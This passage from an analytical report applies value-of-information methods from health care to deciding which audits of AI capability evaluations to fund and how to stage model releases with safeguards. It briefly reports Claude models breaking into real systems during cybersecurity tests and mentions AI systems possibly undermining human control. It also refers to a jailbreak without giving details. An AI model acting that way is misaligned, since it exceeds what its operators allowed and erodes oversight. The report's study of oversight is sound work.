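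| Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs? | Yes, unless the trial reported within three years | Is early access worth what it puts at risk? |

The better choice depended on how long the trial would take. During the trial, patients outside it would go without a drug that probably helped them, and only later patients would benefit from the results. Allowing the drug only in research would produce about 1,300 more units of health than immediate approval if the trial took two years, but 4,700 fewer if it took seven.

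The trial might also never produce results. Immediate approval was the better choice if the results were certain but would take four years, or if they would take one year but had only a 50% chance of arriving. Claxton and colleagues thought a suitable trial was unlikely to produce results quickly and reliably enough, so their analysis supports approval.

### Costs that cannot be recovered

Clopidogrel initially costs more than its early benefits are worth, and takes about five years to break even for each patient. This did not count against approving it, because a patient with an acute heart condition cannot wait years for a trial to finish.

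The other treatment, enhanced external counterpulsation, uses a machine to relieve chronic angina. Researchers assessed it for a UK research programme, though NICE never considered it. The machines account for 19% of the total cost, and each patient takes about 14 years to break even. Because the condition is chronic, patients can start treatment later if the results are good. Allowing the treatment only in research was therefore better than approving it and running the same study after approval, as long as the results arrived within nine years. With a three-year study, the advantage was about 3,600 units of health.

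An irreversible consequence is a reason to wait only if waiting could avoid it and new evidence might change the decision. A developer therefore has reason to delay publishing a model's weights while an audit is under way, because it can never recall them and the audit's findings might change its decision to publish.

A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers and restore it later. Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the two models returned to service after a jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, had prompted US export controls. The new safeguards on Fable 5 blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. But if someone uses a model for an attack during the audit, withdrawing it afterwards does not undo the damage.

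### Whether the audit will still happen

A developer can still do most audits of evaluation flaws after release. It still has the model's answers, the grading scripts and the training data, so it can check for strict grading or contamination as easily as before. Uplift studies are an exception because they need a comparison group without the model, which is harder to arrange once anyone can use it.

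The developer may still lose interest. Claxton and colleagues (2012) note that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research they had promised. They explain that without this research, NICE would have the same evidence as when it approved the treatment, and patients could reasonably object if it withdrew the treatment.

A developer that releases a model with standard safeguards and promises to audit it later creates the same problem, since nothing changes if the audit never happens. If it starts with heightened safeguards and relaxes them only after the audit, it has a reason to finish the audit, because the safeguards remain a burden until then.

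### Restricted and staged releases in 2026

Releasing a model to a limited group is the closest equivalent of "only in research". In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The government requested the restriction, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that the company's next step would depend on how the limited release went. Such a release works as a study only if someone collects evidence that could change that next step.

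Anthropic instead released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with heightened safeguards and relaxed some of them later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, explains that the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly. When a request triggers a safeguard, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic accepted that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the safeguards.

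About eight weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its rules for blocking biology questions. This cut the number of biology requests passed to the older model by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The new rules interfered less with legitimate use, but the company still believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

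Improving safeguards in this way can also reduce the need for audits. If the developer in the running example could reduce the loss due to needless safeguards from 10 to 4, heightened safeguards would have an expected loss of 3.6 instead of 9. The EVPI would also fall to 3.6, so an audit programme costing 5 would no longer be worthwhile.

Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5 and with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It has kept the two tiers, so anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Restricted access can therefore be a lasting arrangement as well as a step towards general release.

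### The running example over a year

Suppose the invented model will be in service for 52 weeks, its audits take four weeks and resolve all doubts, and losses accrue evenly over the year. The expected loss in those four weeks is 9 × 4/52, or about 0.69, with heightened safeguards and 10 × 4/52, or about 0.77, with standard safeguards.

The table also includes the restricted option described earlier, which loses $40 million if the model is above the threshold and $4 million if it is below. Holding the model back costs $180,000 per day of delay, as before. All losses in the table are in millions of dollars.

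| What the developer does during the audit | Expected loss before it can act on the result |
|---|---|
| Holds the model back | 5.04 |
| Gives access to vetted customers only | 0.58 |
| Releases on its own servers with heightened safeguards | 0.69 |
| Releases on its own servers with standard safeguards | 0.77 |
| Publishes the weights with standard safeguards | 10 |

Without an audit, the developer would use heightened safeguards all year, with an expected loss of 9. If it uses them during the audit and then chooses the right option, its expected loss is 0.69. The audit can reduce losses only in the remaining 48 weeks, so the EVPI falls from 9 to about 8.3.

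If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot act on what a later audit finds, so the audit does not reduce the expected loss of 10, though it might inform the next release. The loss could exceed 10 because copies would remain in use after the 52 weeks. The developer could instead host the model with heightened safeguards for four weeks first, and publish the weights only if the audit shows that the model is below the threshold.

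Heightened and standard safeguards have similar losses during the audit because the 10% chance that the model is above the threshold is close to the break-even probability of 9.1%. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore widen the gap between them or reverse the order:

- **Early harm.** Attackers might rush to use a new model before the developer notices. If 20% of the year's harm fell in the first four weeks, standard safeguards would lose 2 during the audit instead of 0.77.
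- **Set-up costs.** Suppose that 2 of the 10 spent on heightened safeguards went on building a monitoring system. If the model turned out to be below the threshold, the developer could not recover that money. Using heightened safeguards during the audit would then lose about 2.35, so it would be better to start with standard safeguards.

The second case resembles that of the angina machines, where waiting avoids a purchase that may prove unnecessary. This case applies only to a hosted model whose safeguards the developer can strengthen quickly.

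### When delay is the largest cost of an audit

Holding the model back for four weeks can make a useful audit worse than no audit, because the developer loses more from one day's delay than it spends on the strict-grading audit's reviewers and computing. The audit is imperfect and leaves an expected loss of 6.365 over a full year, or about 5.88 over 48 weeks. Adding the 5.04 lost by holding the model back gives about 10.9, compared with 9 for releasing at once with heightened safeguards and never auditing. If the developer instead runs the same audit while the model is in use with heightened safeguards, the expected loss is 0.69 during the audit and 5.88 afterwards, or about 6.57 in total. After paying for reviewers and computing, the developer is about 2.3 better off than with no audit.

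In this example, releasing the model with heightened safeguards has an expected loss of about $25,000 a day. Holding the model back is better only if each day of delay costs less than that. Holding it back may also be necessary if the safeguards are not ready.

If the developer has to hold the model back, the chance that the audit finishes on time matters, as it did for the clopidogrel trial. An audit certain to settle every doubt in four weeks would reduce the expected loss from 9 to 5.04, before the audit's other costs. If there were only a 50% chance of getting the results, and the developer released with heightened safeguards after four weeks if they didn't arrive, the expected loss would be 9.19, so it would be better to release with those safeguards at once.

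A long audit is also less useful if new models arrive quickly. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 22 weeks after Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 in between. If the running example's losses were spread over 22 weeks instead of 52, a four-week audit would be worth at most 7.4, and a 12-week audit at most 4.1.

### When evidence from use can replace an audit

A restricted release can show directly what a model can do, even if its evaluation was flawed. Experienced users may find ways to get better results than the evaluators did, so their work could replace the expensive audit for weak elicitation. A restricted release is less helpful for finding out whether a grading script rejects correct answers.

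The value of this evidence depends on how likely the users are to expose a dangerous model. Suppose that they would expose a model above the threshold half the time and would never raise a false alarm. If they reported nothing, the chance that the model was above the threshold would fall from 10% to 5.3%, and the developer could switch to standard safeguards. Over a full year, this evidence would be worth 4, compared with 2.635 for the strict-grading audit. The two would be worth the same if the users had about a 36% chance of exposing a dangerous model. If the chance were 10% or less, a month without reports would not justify switching safeguards.

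That chance may be low for a small group of approved partners, who have no reason to attempt an attack. It would be higher if the developer asked some of them to test the dangerous abilities and report what they found.

Safeguards can also keep developers from seeing what a model can do. When Fable 5 passes a biology question to an older model, the exchange can show whether the safeguard blocked a harmless request, but not how Fable 5 would have answered. Ordinary use of a heavily safeguarded model is therefore better evidence about how much its safeguards hinder harmless use than about its ability. To learn about its ability, the developer needs some trusted users with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic has with Mythos.

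Evidence from use can replace an audit before release if the developer can observe the relevant use, tighten the safeguards quickly and accept the harm that might happen before then. A developer who publishes a model's weights usually cannot observe how others use them and can never recall them, so the audit has to come before publication.

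## How value-of-information analysis has fared in health care and in AI

A few health organisations have tried using value-of-information analysis to choose which research to fund. In these pilots, analysts produced the figures in time, but there is little evidence that the figures changed which research went ahead.

### Pilots that ranked medical research

The British health service has a programme that commissions research on treatments and tests, and panels of experts recommend which suggested topics to fund. In 2002 and 2003, *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) estimated the value of further research on four topics: screening for an eye disease, manual therapy for asthma, manual therapy for chronic lung disease, and antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. Each analysis took about six weeks of researchers' time, spread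 over 10 to 12 weeks.

For the urinary infections, the analysts compared long-term antibiotics with intermittent treatment in eight groups of children. Long-term treatment was clearly better value in all eight, so that comparison needed no more research. The choice of antibiotic was still uncertain. Removing all uncertainty would be worth about £2.2 million for three-year-old girls without urinary reflux, a condition in which urine flows back towards the kidneys, but only about £23,000 for three-year-old boys with it. A new trial was therefore more likely to be worth its cost in girls, and would have to follow them for more than six months.

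Of 21 panel members who gave feedback on a scale of 1 to 5, nine gave the lowest score for how much the analysis had contributed to their decision, and three gave a 4 or 5. Eight gave a 4 or 5 for how helpful such analyses could be in future. One panel changed its decision, but senior staff thought this might have been because its members had looked again at the research question. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) cites a later account in which two of the British researchers reported no effect on decisions.

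A second British pilot concerned NICE, which often recommends further research when it appraises a treatment. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005) took no more than four weeks to reanalyse six topics from recent appraisals. The EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for a method of cervical screening to £865 million for drugs that help prevent further strokes. The low figure suggested that more research on the screening method should not be a priority, although the original report had recommended it.

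These analyses came after the appraisals, so they could not have changed the appraisals. NICE also had no power to fund the research it recommended. PCORI's *Value of Information Analysis*, a set of slides from a US research funder, reports that NICE's recommendations had limited impact on which studies British funders commissioned. The slides list some influence elsewhere, including on decisions about infections in newborn babies and how long patients should take clopidogrel.

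The US pilot measured the effect on decisions more directly. SWOG is a network of researchers who run cancer trials. Its executive committee scores proposed trials from 1 (best) to 5 and sends those with good scores to the National Cancer Institute for possible funding. Between 2015 and 2016, the committee scored nine proposals before and after seeing an estimate of each trial's value.

| Proposed trial | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
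|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast, 276 patients | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, 86 patients | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, 102 patients | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

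Eight of the nine scores changed, and seven of those got worse. If the committee had been able to forward only four proposals, the bladder trial would have replaced the gastric one. But no proposal moved between approval and rejection, and the trial with by far the highest estimated value kept its poor score of 4.

It is also unclear how much of the change the estimates caused. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 for the five trials with negative estimates and 0.05 for the other four, but with so few proposals this difference could be chance, and Carlson and colleagues found no statistically significant association. No comparison group rescored the proposals without seeing the estimates, so some scores might have changed anyway.

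Of the 12 committee members who answered a survey, six thought the estimates had helped the review and one thought they had hindered it. Five favoured adding the estimates permanently, five were neutral and two were against.

Some researchers objected that the method put their trials at a disadvantage because of the price of the drugs they were testing. High drug prices were often the main reason for a negative estimate. A negative estimate presumably means that doctors would adopt a successful drug even if its benefits did not justify its price, much as the fixed rule in the running example could force the developer into a worse choice. In response, the analysts added an estimate that left out treatment costs. They also added an estimate of value per patient, because researchers studying rare cancers thought totals for the whole population put them at a disadvantage.

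### Why few organisations use it

By 2020, researchers were publishing more value-of-information analyses, but Fenwick and colleagues concluded that few real decisions used them. They attributed this partly to a perception that the analyses are complex, slow to compute, hard to interpret and missing important uncertainties. They also mentioned a shortage of people who know the methods.

Reviews of the literature mainly describe the analyses themselves. *Exploring the VALUE of Information Analysis Empirical Landscape* (2020) found 30 relevant studies, more than 80% of them from the previous ten years. Most accompanied an economic evaluation of a treatment, and 29 reported the EVPI in monetary terms. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, which covers studies up to May 2025, summarises the designs and results of analyses in that field. These counts show that academics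 use the method, but not whether funders used the results.

Computing time is now a smaller obstacle, because regression can replace the slowest simulations and free software can do the calculation. The shortage of analysts is harder to solve. In 2004 the British research programme was preparing summaries of about 45 topics a year. Valuing all of them, at six weeks each, would have taken 270 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy about six full-time researchers. The pilot's researchers considered this unrealistic and suggested analysing only some of the topics.

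The complaint about missing uncertainties is partly justified. The NICE pilot found that leaving out an alternative treatment might not change which treatment is recommended, but could substantially change the value of further research. Similarly, leaving the option of restricted access out of a loss table can change the value of an audit.

Other obstacles have little to do with the calculation. The body that pays for treatments may not be the one that funds research, as with NICE. Doctors may not follow the evidence even after a study settles a question. Decision-makers may also care about public opinion or ethics, which a standard analysis leaves out. Carlson and colleagues conclude that the barriers are mainly cultural, and faster software would not remove those.

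### Minimal modelling

Minimal modelling is a way to estimate the value of a study without building a full decision model, which may follow patients through many stages of a disease, with costs and quality of life at each stage. The analyst models only the link between the outcome the study will measure and the final outcomes that matter for the decision. Fenwick and colleagues suggest it when no decision model exists or there is no time to build one.

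In the SWOG pilot, it worked as follows:

1. The analysts divided patients into up to three groups: those who had not yet reached the trial's main endpoint, those who had reached it and were still alive, and those who had died.
2. They took the survival figures for the comparison treatment from the trial proposal and assumed that patients reached the endpoint at a constant rate.
3. They gave the new treatment's effect a probability distribution, based on expert judgement or on how often earlier SWOG trials had succeeded.
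4. They simulated the results of a trial of the proposed size and length, then compared the health and costs that would follow from decisions made with and without those results.
5. They multiplied the gain by the number of future patients over ten years, allowing for the delay before the trial reported and discounting later benefits by 3% a year.

PCORI, which funded the pilot, reports that the quicker process took less than a week per proposal instead of several months, but warns that it may not work as well.

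Some of the method's limits follow from its steps. It could not easily value a study with no comparison group, and its assumption of a constant rate will be wrong for some diseases. A model built around one endpoint also gives less guidance on what else to study. The full model of urinary infections could compare the value of studying antibiotics' effects before and after six months, the risk of kidney damage, and the effect of an infection on quality of life. A minimal model might have valued a proposed trial without showing that the trial should last longer.

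A developer could use a similar shortcut for an audit. Suppose the developer in the running example has no flaw register but judges that the model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, that the grading has a 10% chance of being too strict, and that the model's chance of being above the threshold would be 5% if the grading were known to be sound. The chance must then be 55% if the grading is too strict, because 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. With the same loss table, learning whether the grading is too strict is worth $4.05 million, as in the full calculation.

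But the result depends heavily on the third judgement. If the guess were 8% instead of 5%, the value would fall to $1.08 million. The register calculates this percentage from the estimates for the other flaws, whereas the shortcut requires someone to guess it. The shortcut also can't show that learning about strict grading and weak elicitation together is worth 8.1. It is therefore better suited to a quick decision about one audit than to choosing a set.

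### The nearest work in AI

The closest AI research estimates the value of whole tests and pilots or compares them. None of the three papers discussed here uses EVPPI or EVSI to rank suspected flaws within an evaluation.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how well a set of tests tracks dangerous capabilities as AI systems improve. They put all dangers on a single scale, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. A function *r*(*u*), the test sensitivity, describes how well the tests detect danger at each level *u*. If the system's true level is *y*ₜ, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *y* is

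*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is the same at every level, say *k*, evaluators have a 1 − e^(−*kg*) chance of noticing that a system *g* points above a threshold has passed it. For example, with a *k* of 0.1 per point, they would have a 39% chance of noticing this for a system 5 points above the threshold and an 86% chance for one 20 points above. Their estimate would be about 10 points too low on average. With a *k* of 0.3, they would have a 78% chance for the first system, and their estimate would be about 3 points too low on average.

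The model therefore measures how far behind the tests are likely to be. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests close to the abilities of current systems and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition between developers can limit spending on tests or stop developers from acting on the results.

The model leaves out the harm a dangerous system could do, so it cannot be used to estimate the dollar value of better tests. A developer could estimate that value by adding its own loss table. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being 5 points above the threshold and is otherwise below it, with the losses from the running example. Tests with a *k* of 0.1 would have an EVSI of about $2.9 million, and tests with a *k* of 0.3 about $6.8 million, so improving the tests would be worth up to $3.8 million for this decision.

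An auditor would struggle to use the model for some flaws, because it assumes that a system always fails tests of dangers beyond its true level. Under this assumption, tests can miss a danger but never overstate one, so the model excludes contamination and lenient grading. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity function is usually hard to estimate accurately.

Regulators face a related question when they decide which evaluations to require. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators' demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply the three parts of this legal test:

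- **Suitability.** The evaluation must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessity.** No other evaluation may be at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes money, staff time and computing, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.
- **Balance.** The burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

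Possible evaluations can be plotted on a graph of burden against effectiveness. The necessary ones form a frontier, along which more effectiveness always means more burden. The case study places three cybersecurity tests on such a frontier. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, such as which section of code contains the vulnerability. A model that fails even with this help probably poses little risk of this kind, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might start with the cheapest test and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

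The frontier rules out wasteful evaluations but does not determine which of the remaining ones to require. Mougan and colleagues call weighing information against burden an open challenge, and think it will always involve some normative judgement.

Value-of-information analysis is one way to weigh an audit's benefit against its burden. In the invented comparison of four designs for a strict-grading audit, each more expensive design also had a higher EVSI, so all four would be on the frontier. Having experts review a sample of tasks had the highest EVSI after subtracting costs. The legal test is less demanding, since it rules out only audits whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit. All four designs would pass, because each was worth more than it cost. For a regulator, the calculation would also need to put a price on intrusion and account for how heavily the costs would fall on a small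 company.

The two approaches also define a useful test differently. Mougan and colleagues measure an evaluation's effectiveness by how much it reveals about a risk. But an evaluation could be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous and still have an EVSI of zero if the developer would use heightened safeguards whatever the result.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* calculates the EVSI of a company's AI pilot, meaning what a pilot of a given size would be worth over three years, by assuming normal distributions for the tool's uncertain benefit and for the pilot's results. The EVSI depends on what the company can observe in the pilot. For example, if a system designed to issue refunds by itself issues none during a trial run, the company can measure its errors but not its financial benefit, so the EVSI for that benefit is zero. The company might still fund the run to learn the error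 rate.

In another example, a company runs a small pilot of 300 cases a day. Without any controls, unsafe refunds at that volume would cost an expected $219,000 a year, which is within the company's $300,000 limit. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, they would cost about $1.2 million. To keep the cost within the limit, controls would have to stop 75% of unsafe refunds, but the existing ones would stop only about 31%. An acceptable pilot result therefore does not justify the larger release. The companies and figures are synthetic, and the paper's thresholds still need testing in the field, so there is no evidence yet that the method leads to better choices of pilot.

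### Which health-care findings apply to audits

In health care, the closest parallel to auditing an AI evaluation may be research on how to run clinical trials. Trial teams sometimes test a procedure, such as a way of recruiting patients, in a small study within a larger trial. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) adds a value-of-information criterion to five existing ones for deciding whether to test a procedure again. Evidence on most procedures is so sparse that the original five would rarely have led anyone to stop testing. A checklist of reasons to doubt an AI evaluation could similarly make almost every evaluation seem to need an audit.

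Several difficulties from the health-care pilots would probably recur in AI. SWOG's clinical experts found it hard to express their uncertainty about a treatment as numbers, and engineers may find it just as hard to do this for a grading flaw. People may also dispute the method when its results count against their project, as some cancer researchers did. A launch team might object that the loss table exaggerates the danger of its model, which is another reason to settle the table first.

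The separation between paying for research and acting on it should matter less in AI than in health care. A developer pays for its own audits, makes the release decision and controls the safeguards, so it does not face the health-care problem of persuading thousands of doctors to follow the evidence. An outside auditor or a regulator without the power to block a release would be in a position more like NICE's.

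A new ranking might also affect audits more than it affected approvals at SWOG. The committee there could approve or reject each proposal separately, so the order changed without changing any approval. If a developer has money for only two audits, a different ranking would lead it to investigate different flaws, though its release decision might stay the same.

AI developers have less time for analysis than health care organizations do. The British analyses took 10 to 12 weeks, too long for a decision like OpenAI's on Astra, which took 25 days. An analysis like SWOG's, which took less than a week, could have informed that decision. A developer could also prepare its loss table and flaw register in advance and update them for each model.

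Estimates of how common flaws are in AI evaluations, and how much they change a score, will probably rest on weaker evidence than the estimates used in health care, where analysts valuing a drug trial can often draw on earlier trials and on national statistics for the number of patients. Faster computation would not make up for poor estimates.

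## Testing whether the ranking can be trusted

The losses and probabilities behind a ranking are rough estimates, so a developer should recalculate it with other plausible figures before spending money on audits. The developer should also consider which flaws nobody has listed, and whether the people choosing the audits prefer a particular answer.

### When the losses are uncertain

The table shows the value of perfect information about each flaw in the running example, in millions of dollars, if the loss from too few safeguards changed from 100 and the loss from needless safeguards stayed at 10.

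| Loss from too few safeguards | Option without an audit | Contamination | Strict grading | Weak elicitation | Strict grading and weak elicitation together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Standard | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | Heightened | 4.45 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| 200 | Heightened | 3.95 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | Heightened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

With a loss of 50, the break-even probability rises to 16.7% and the developer starts with standard safeguards, so an audit is useful if it could justify heightened ones. Confirming strict grading would raise the chance that the model is above the threshold to 55%, making heightened safeguards much better than standard ones. Ruling out contamination would raise it only to 19%, so switching would gain little. The strict grading audit therefore moves above the contamination audit in the ranking.

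With a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability is just under 1%. Even if an audit confirms contamination, there is still a 1% chance that the model is above the threshold, so the developer keeps heightened safeguards whatever any single audit finds. Auditing strict grading and weak elicitation together is still worth 8.1, because the model must be below the threshold if neither flaw is present.

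Contamination and strict grading swap ranks at a loss of 90, where the developer's starting option also changes. An estimate of 100 is too close to 90 to support a firm ranking of single flaws. However, the three-audit plan described earlier is best at all four losses in the table if the audits are perfectly accurate. Its net gain is 3.35 at a loss of 50 and 7.35 at the other three.

Inaccurate audits can be worth less when the stakes are high. Suppose each of the three audits has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. Together they are worth 5.4 if the loss is 100, but only 1.3 if it is 1,000, which is less than the 2.4 they cost. In the second case, the developer would need more accurate audits or should keep the heightened safeguards.

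### When the developer bears only part of the harm

The row for a loss of 50 also applies to a developer that bears half the harm from a dangerous release but the full cost of needless safeguards. This developer starts with standard safeguards and values the contamination audit at 0.7.

The public bears the full loss of 100. Without an audit, the developer chooses standard safeguards, and the public's expected loss is 10. After the contamination audit, the developer would choose the right option more often, and that loss would fall to 4.55. The audit is therefore worth 5.45 to the public, more than the 5.05 from auditing strict grading. If the contamination audit cost 1, the developer would refuse to pay for it, even though its public benefit would be over five times its price.

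A developer can avoid this by using public losses in its table, but may have little reason to. A regulator could instead require the audit, pay for it, or make the developer liable for more of the harm. To value an audit, the regulator should predict what the developer would do after each finding and count the public losses from those choices.

Legitimate users may also bear some of the loss from needless safeguards. If the developer bore half of each loss, the ranking would not change, but every audit would be worth half as much to the developer.

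### Flaws missing from the register

Rothery and colleagues warn that ignoring uncertainty about a model's structure is the same as assuming the model is perfect. They describe four ways to handle this uncertainty. The analyst can report results under several structures, add an unknown that determines which structure applies, average the results of several structures, or estimate directly how far the model's answer might be from the truth.

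The running example assumes that the effects of flaws add up. If they multiplied instead, the true score with contamination, strict grading and weak elicitation would be about 51 instead of 54. This change would not move the true score for any combination of flaws across the threshold, so the ranking would stay the same.

Unlisted flaws are a more serious problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw nobody has thought of puts the model above 50, whatever else is true. The value of auditing contamination then falls from 4.45 to 1.7, and the values for strict grading and weak elicitation fall from 4.05 to 0. Perfect information about every listed flaw is worth 4.05 instead of 9. If the chance of such a flaw were above the break-even probability of 9.1%, no findings about the listed flaws could justify standard safeguards, so the developer would have to look for unlisted flaws first.

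In 2026, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious.

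Software can sometimes search everything this way. When experts have to do the reading, a developer can reserve part of its budget for reviewers to examine randomly chosen tasks and transcripts without looking for any particular flaw.

The developer can set the size of this reserve by valuing random checks like any other audit. Suppose the listed audits have shown that no listed flaw puts the model above the threshold, leaving the 5% chance that an unlisted flaw does. Standard safeguards then have an expected loss of $5 million. If each $100,000 of random checks has a 30% chance of finding the flaw when it is present and still undiscovered, the first $100,000 is worth 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million. The second is worth $1.05 million, because the first might already have found the flaw. The eighth is worth about $120,000 and the ninth about $90,000, so the developer should plan to spend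 up to $800,000. If the listed audits together cost $1.65 million on average, random checks would take about a third of the total.

A developer with no such estimates could start from its own history. If 4 of the last 20 flaws it confirmed had not been on the register, a fifth of the budget is a reasonable first guess for random checks. It should raise that share if the checks keep finding unregistered flaws and lower it if they don't.

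### Invented probabilities

Critics may object that a figure like "a 10% chance of strict grading" is invented, and that calculating with it makes a guess look like a measurement. For some risks, better figures may not exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put confident limits on this risk even over a few months.

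One reply is to use ranges. The table shows the value of perfect information when only the probability of strict grading changes.

| Probability of strict grading | Contamination | Strict grading | Weak elicitation | Strict grading and weak elicitation together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 4.45 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 7.2 |

The objection has some force, because weak elicitation goes from first place to no value when the estimate for a different flaw changes, and experts could reasonably give any of these three estimates. However, auditing strict grading and weak elicitation together is worth at least 6.8 in every row, so a developer who compares sets of audits doesn't need to know which row is right.

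Another reply is to calculate the range of probabilities for which an audit is worth its cost. With the other estimates unchanged, the strict-grading audit is worth $300,000 if the probability of strict grading is between 1.8% and 26.5%. Above that range, a clean report would give too little reassurance to justify the cost. Two experts who put the probability at 5% and 20% can therefore agree to commission the audit.

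These replies work less well when many estimates are uncertain at once. If the developer varies all of them over wide ranges, almost any ranking may be possible. It should then present its choice of audits as a judgement, not the result of a calculation. It would still be making a judgement if it left out the numbers, because auditing contamination before grading means deciding which matters more.

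### Extreme harms

Someone who accepts the probabilities may still think expected value is the wrong guide to catastrophe. If a developer multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, the least reliable figures in the analysis may determine the result. Expected value also suits repeated decisions, and a society may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

In the running example, the EVPI never exceeds 9 however large the harm, so an enormous loss does not dominate the value of the audits. The developer can avoid that loss by using heightened safeguards, whose loss is at most 10 more than the best option's. The limit on the EVPI depends on the safeguards working. If they might fail, the table needs a safer option, such as not releasing the model, with its own losses.

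Rothery and colleagues' formulas assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, but they note that some people would accept a smaller expected payoff for certainty. An analyst can represent this preference by weighting large losses more heavily, for example by squaring each loss, so that a loss of 100 counts 100 times as much as a loss of 10. With squared losses, the ranking would match the last row of the earlier table, where no single audit has any value. Risk aversion can therefore make an audit less useful, because the developer becomes less willing to act on good news.

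No evidence can show how much extra weight is right. The analyst also has to add the audit's cost to the other losses before squaring them, because squared losses are not in dollars.

The precautionary principle avoids some of these calculations. Under one common form, people should protect against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will occur. In the running example, the developer would use heightened safeguards unless the audits ruled out every way the model could be above 50. This is similar to the cautious rule that Iskandar studied, under which the decision-maker judges each option by its lowest expected payoff.

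The principle leaves open how strong the evidence must be before the developer can relax its safeguards. An audit can almost never rule out a flaw completely, so a strict version of the principle would keep the safeguards in place forever. Safeguards can also cause serious harm by hindering legitimate users. The principle alone doesn't determine whether to avoid that harm or the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

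None of these replies addresses fairness. A release may harm some people and benefit others, and a table that adds up their gains and losses leaves this out.

### Searching for a convenient answer

A developer can get a misleading result even from accurate audits if it investigates only the flaws whose correction would favor release. Suppose a model scores 55 against a threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards. There is a 50% chance that contamination has raised the score by 10 points and, independently, a 50% chance that strict grading has lowered it by 10. The developer audits only contamination. Half the time it finds the flaw, corrects the score to 45 and releases the model with standard safeguards. In half of those cases, the grading was also too strict and the true score is 55.

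This bias comes from treating unaudited flaws as absent. Value-of-information analysis avoids it by keeping the probability of every flaw that nobody has audited. In the running example, the developer starts with heightened safeguards, so a single audit has value only because it might justify cheaper ones. But in the case above, a developer who found contamination would still assign a 50% chance to a true score of 55, far above the break-even probability, and would keep heightened safeguards.

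Repeating an audit until it gives a convenient result is also misleading. A single audit for strict grading would miss the flaw 20% of the time. If the developer could hire up to three auditors with independent errors and report only the first clean result, a flawed evaluation would get a clean report 49% of the time. After seeing that report, a reader who knew of only one audit would put the chance of strict grading at 2.4%, when it was actually 5.1%.

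The developer can guard against both problems by fixing its plan before the first audit. The plan should list the audits and their order, the findings that would justify each release option, and the conditions for stopping. The developer may need to add an audit when someone discovers a new flaw, but it should record the reason before seeing the results. It should also tell the decision-makers about every audit it commissioned, including any it cancelled.

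Past audits can reveal this kind of bias. If the register predicted errors in both directions but nearly every confirmed flaw helped a release, the developer should check which suspected flaws it chose not to investigate.

### How independent outside auditors are

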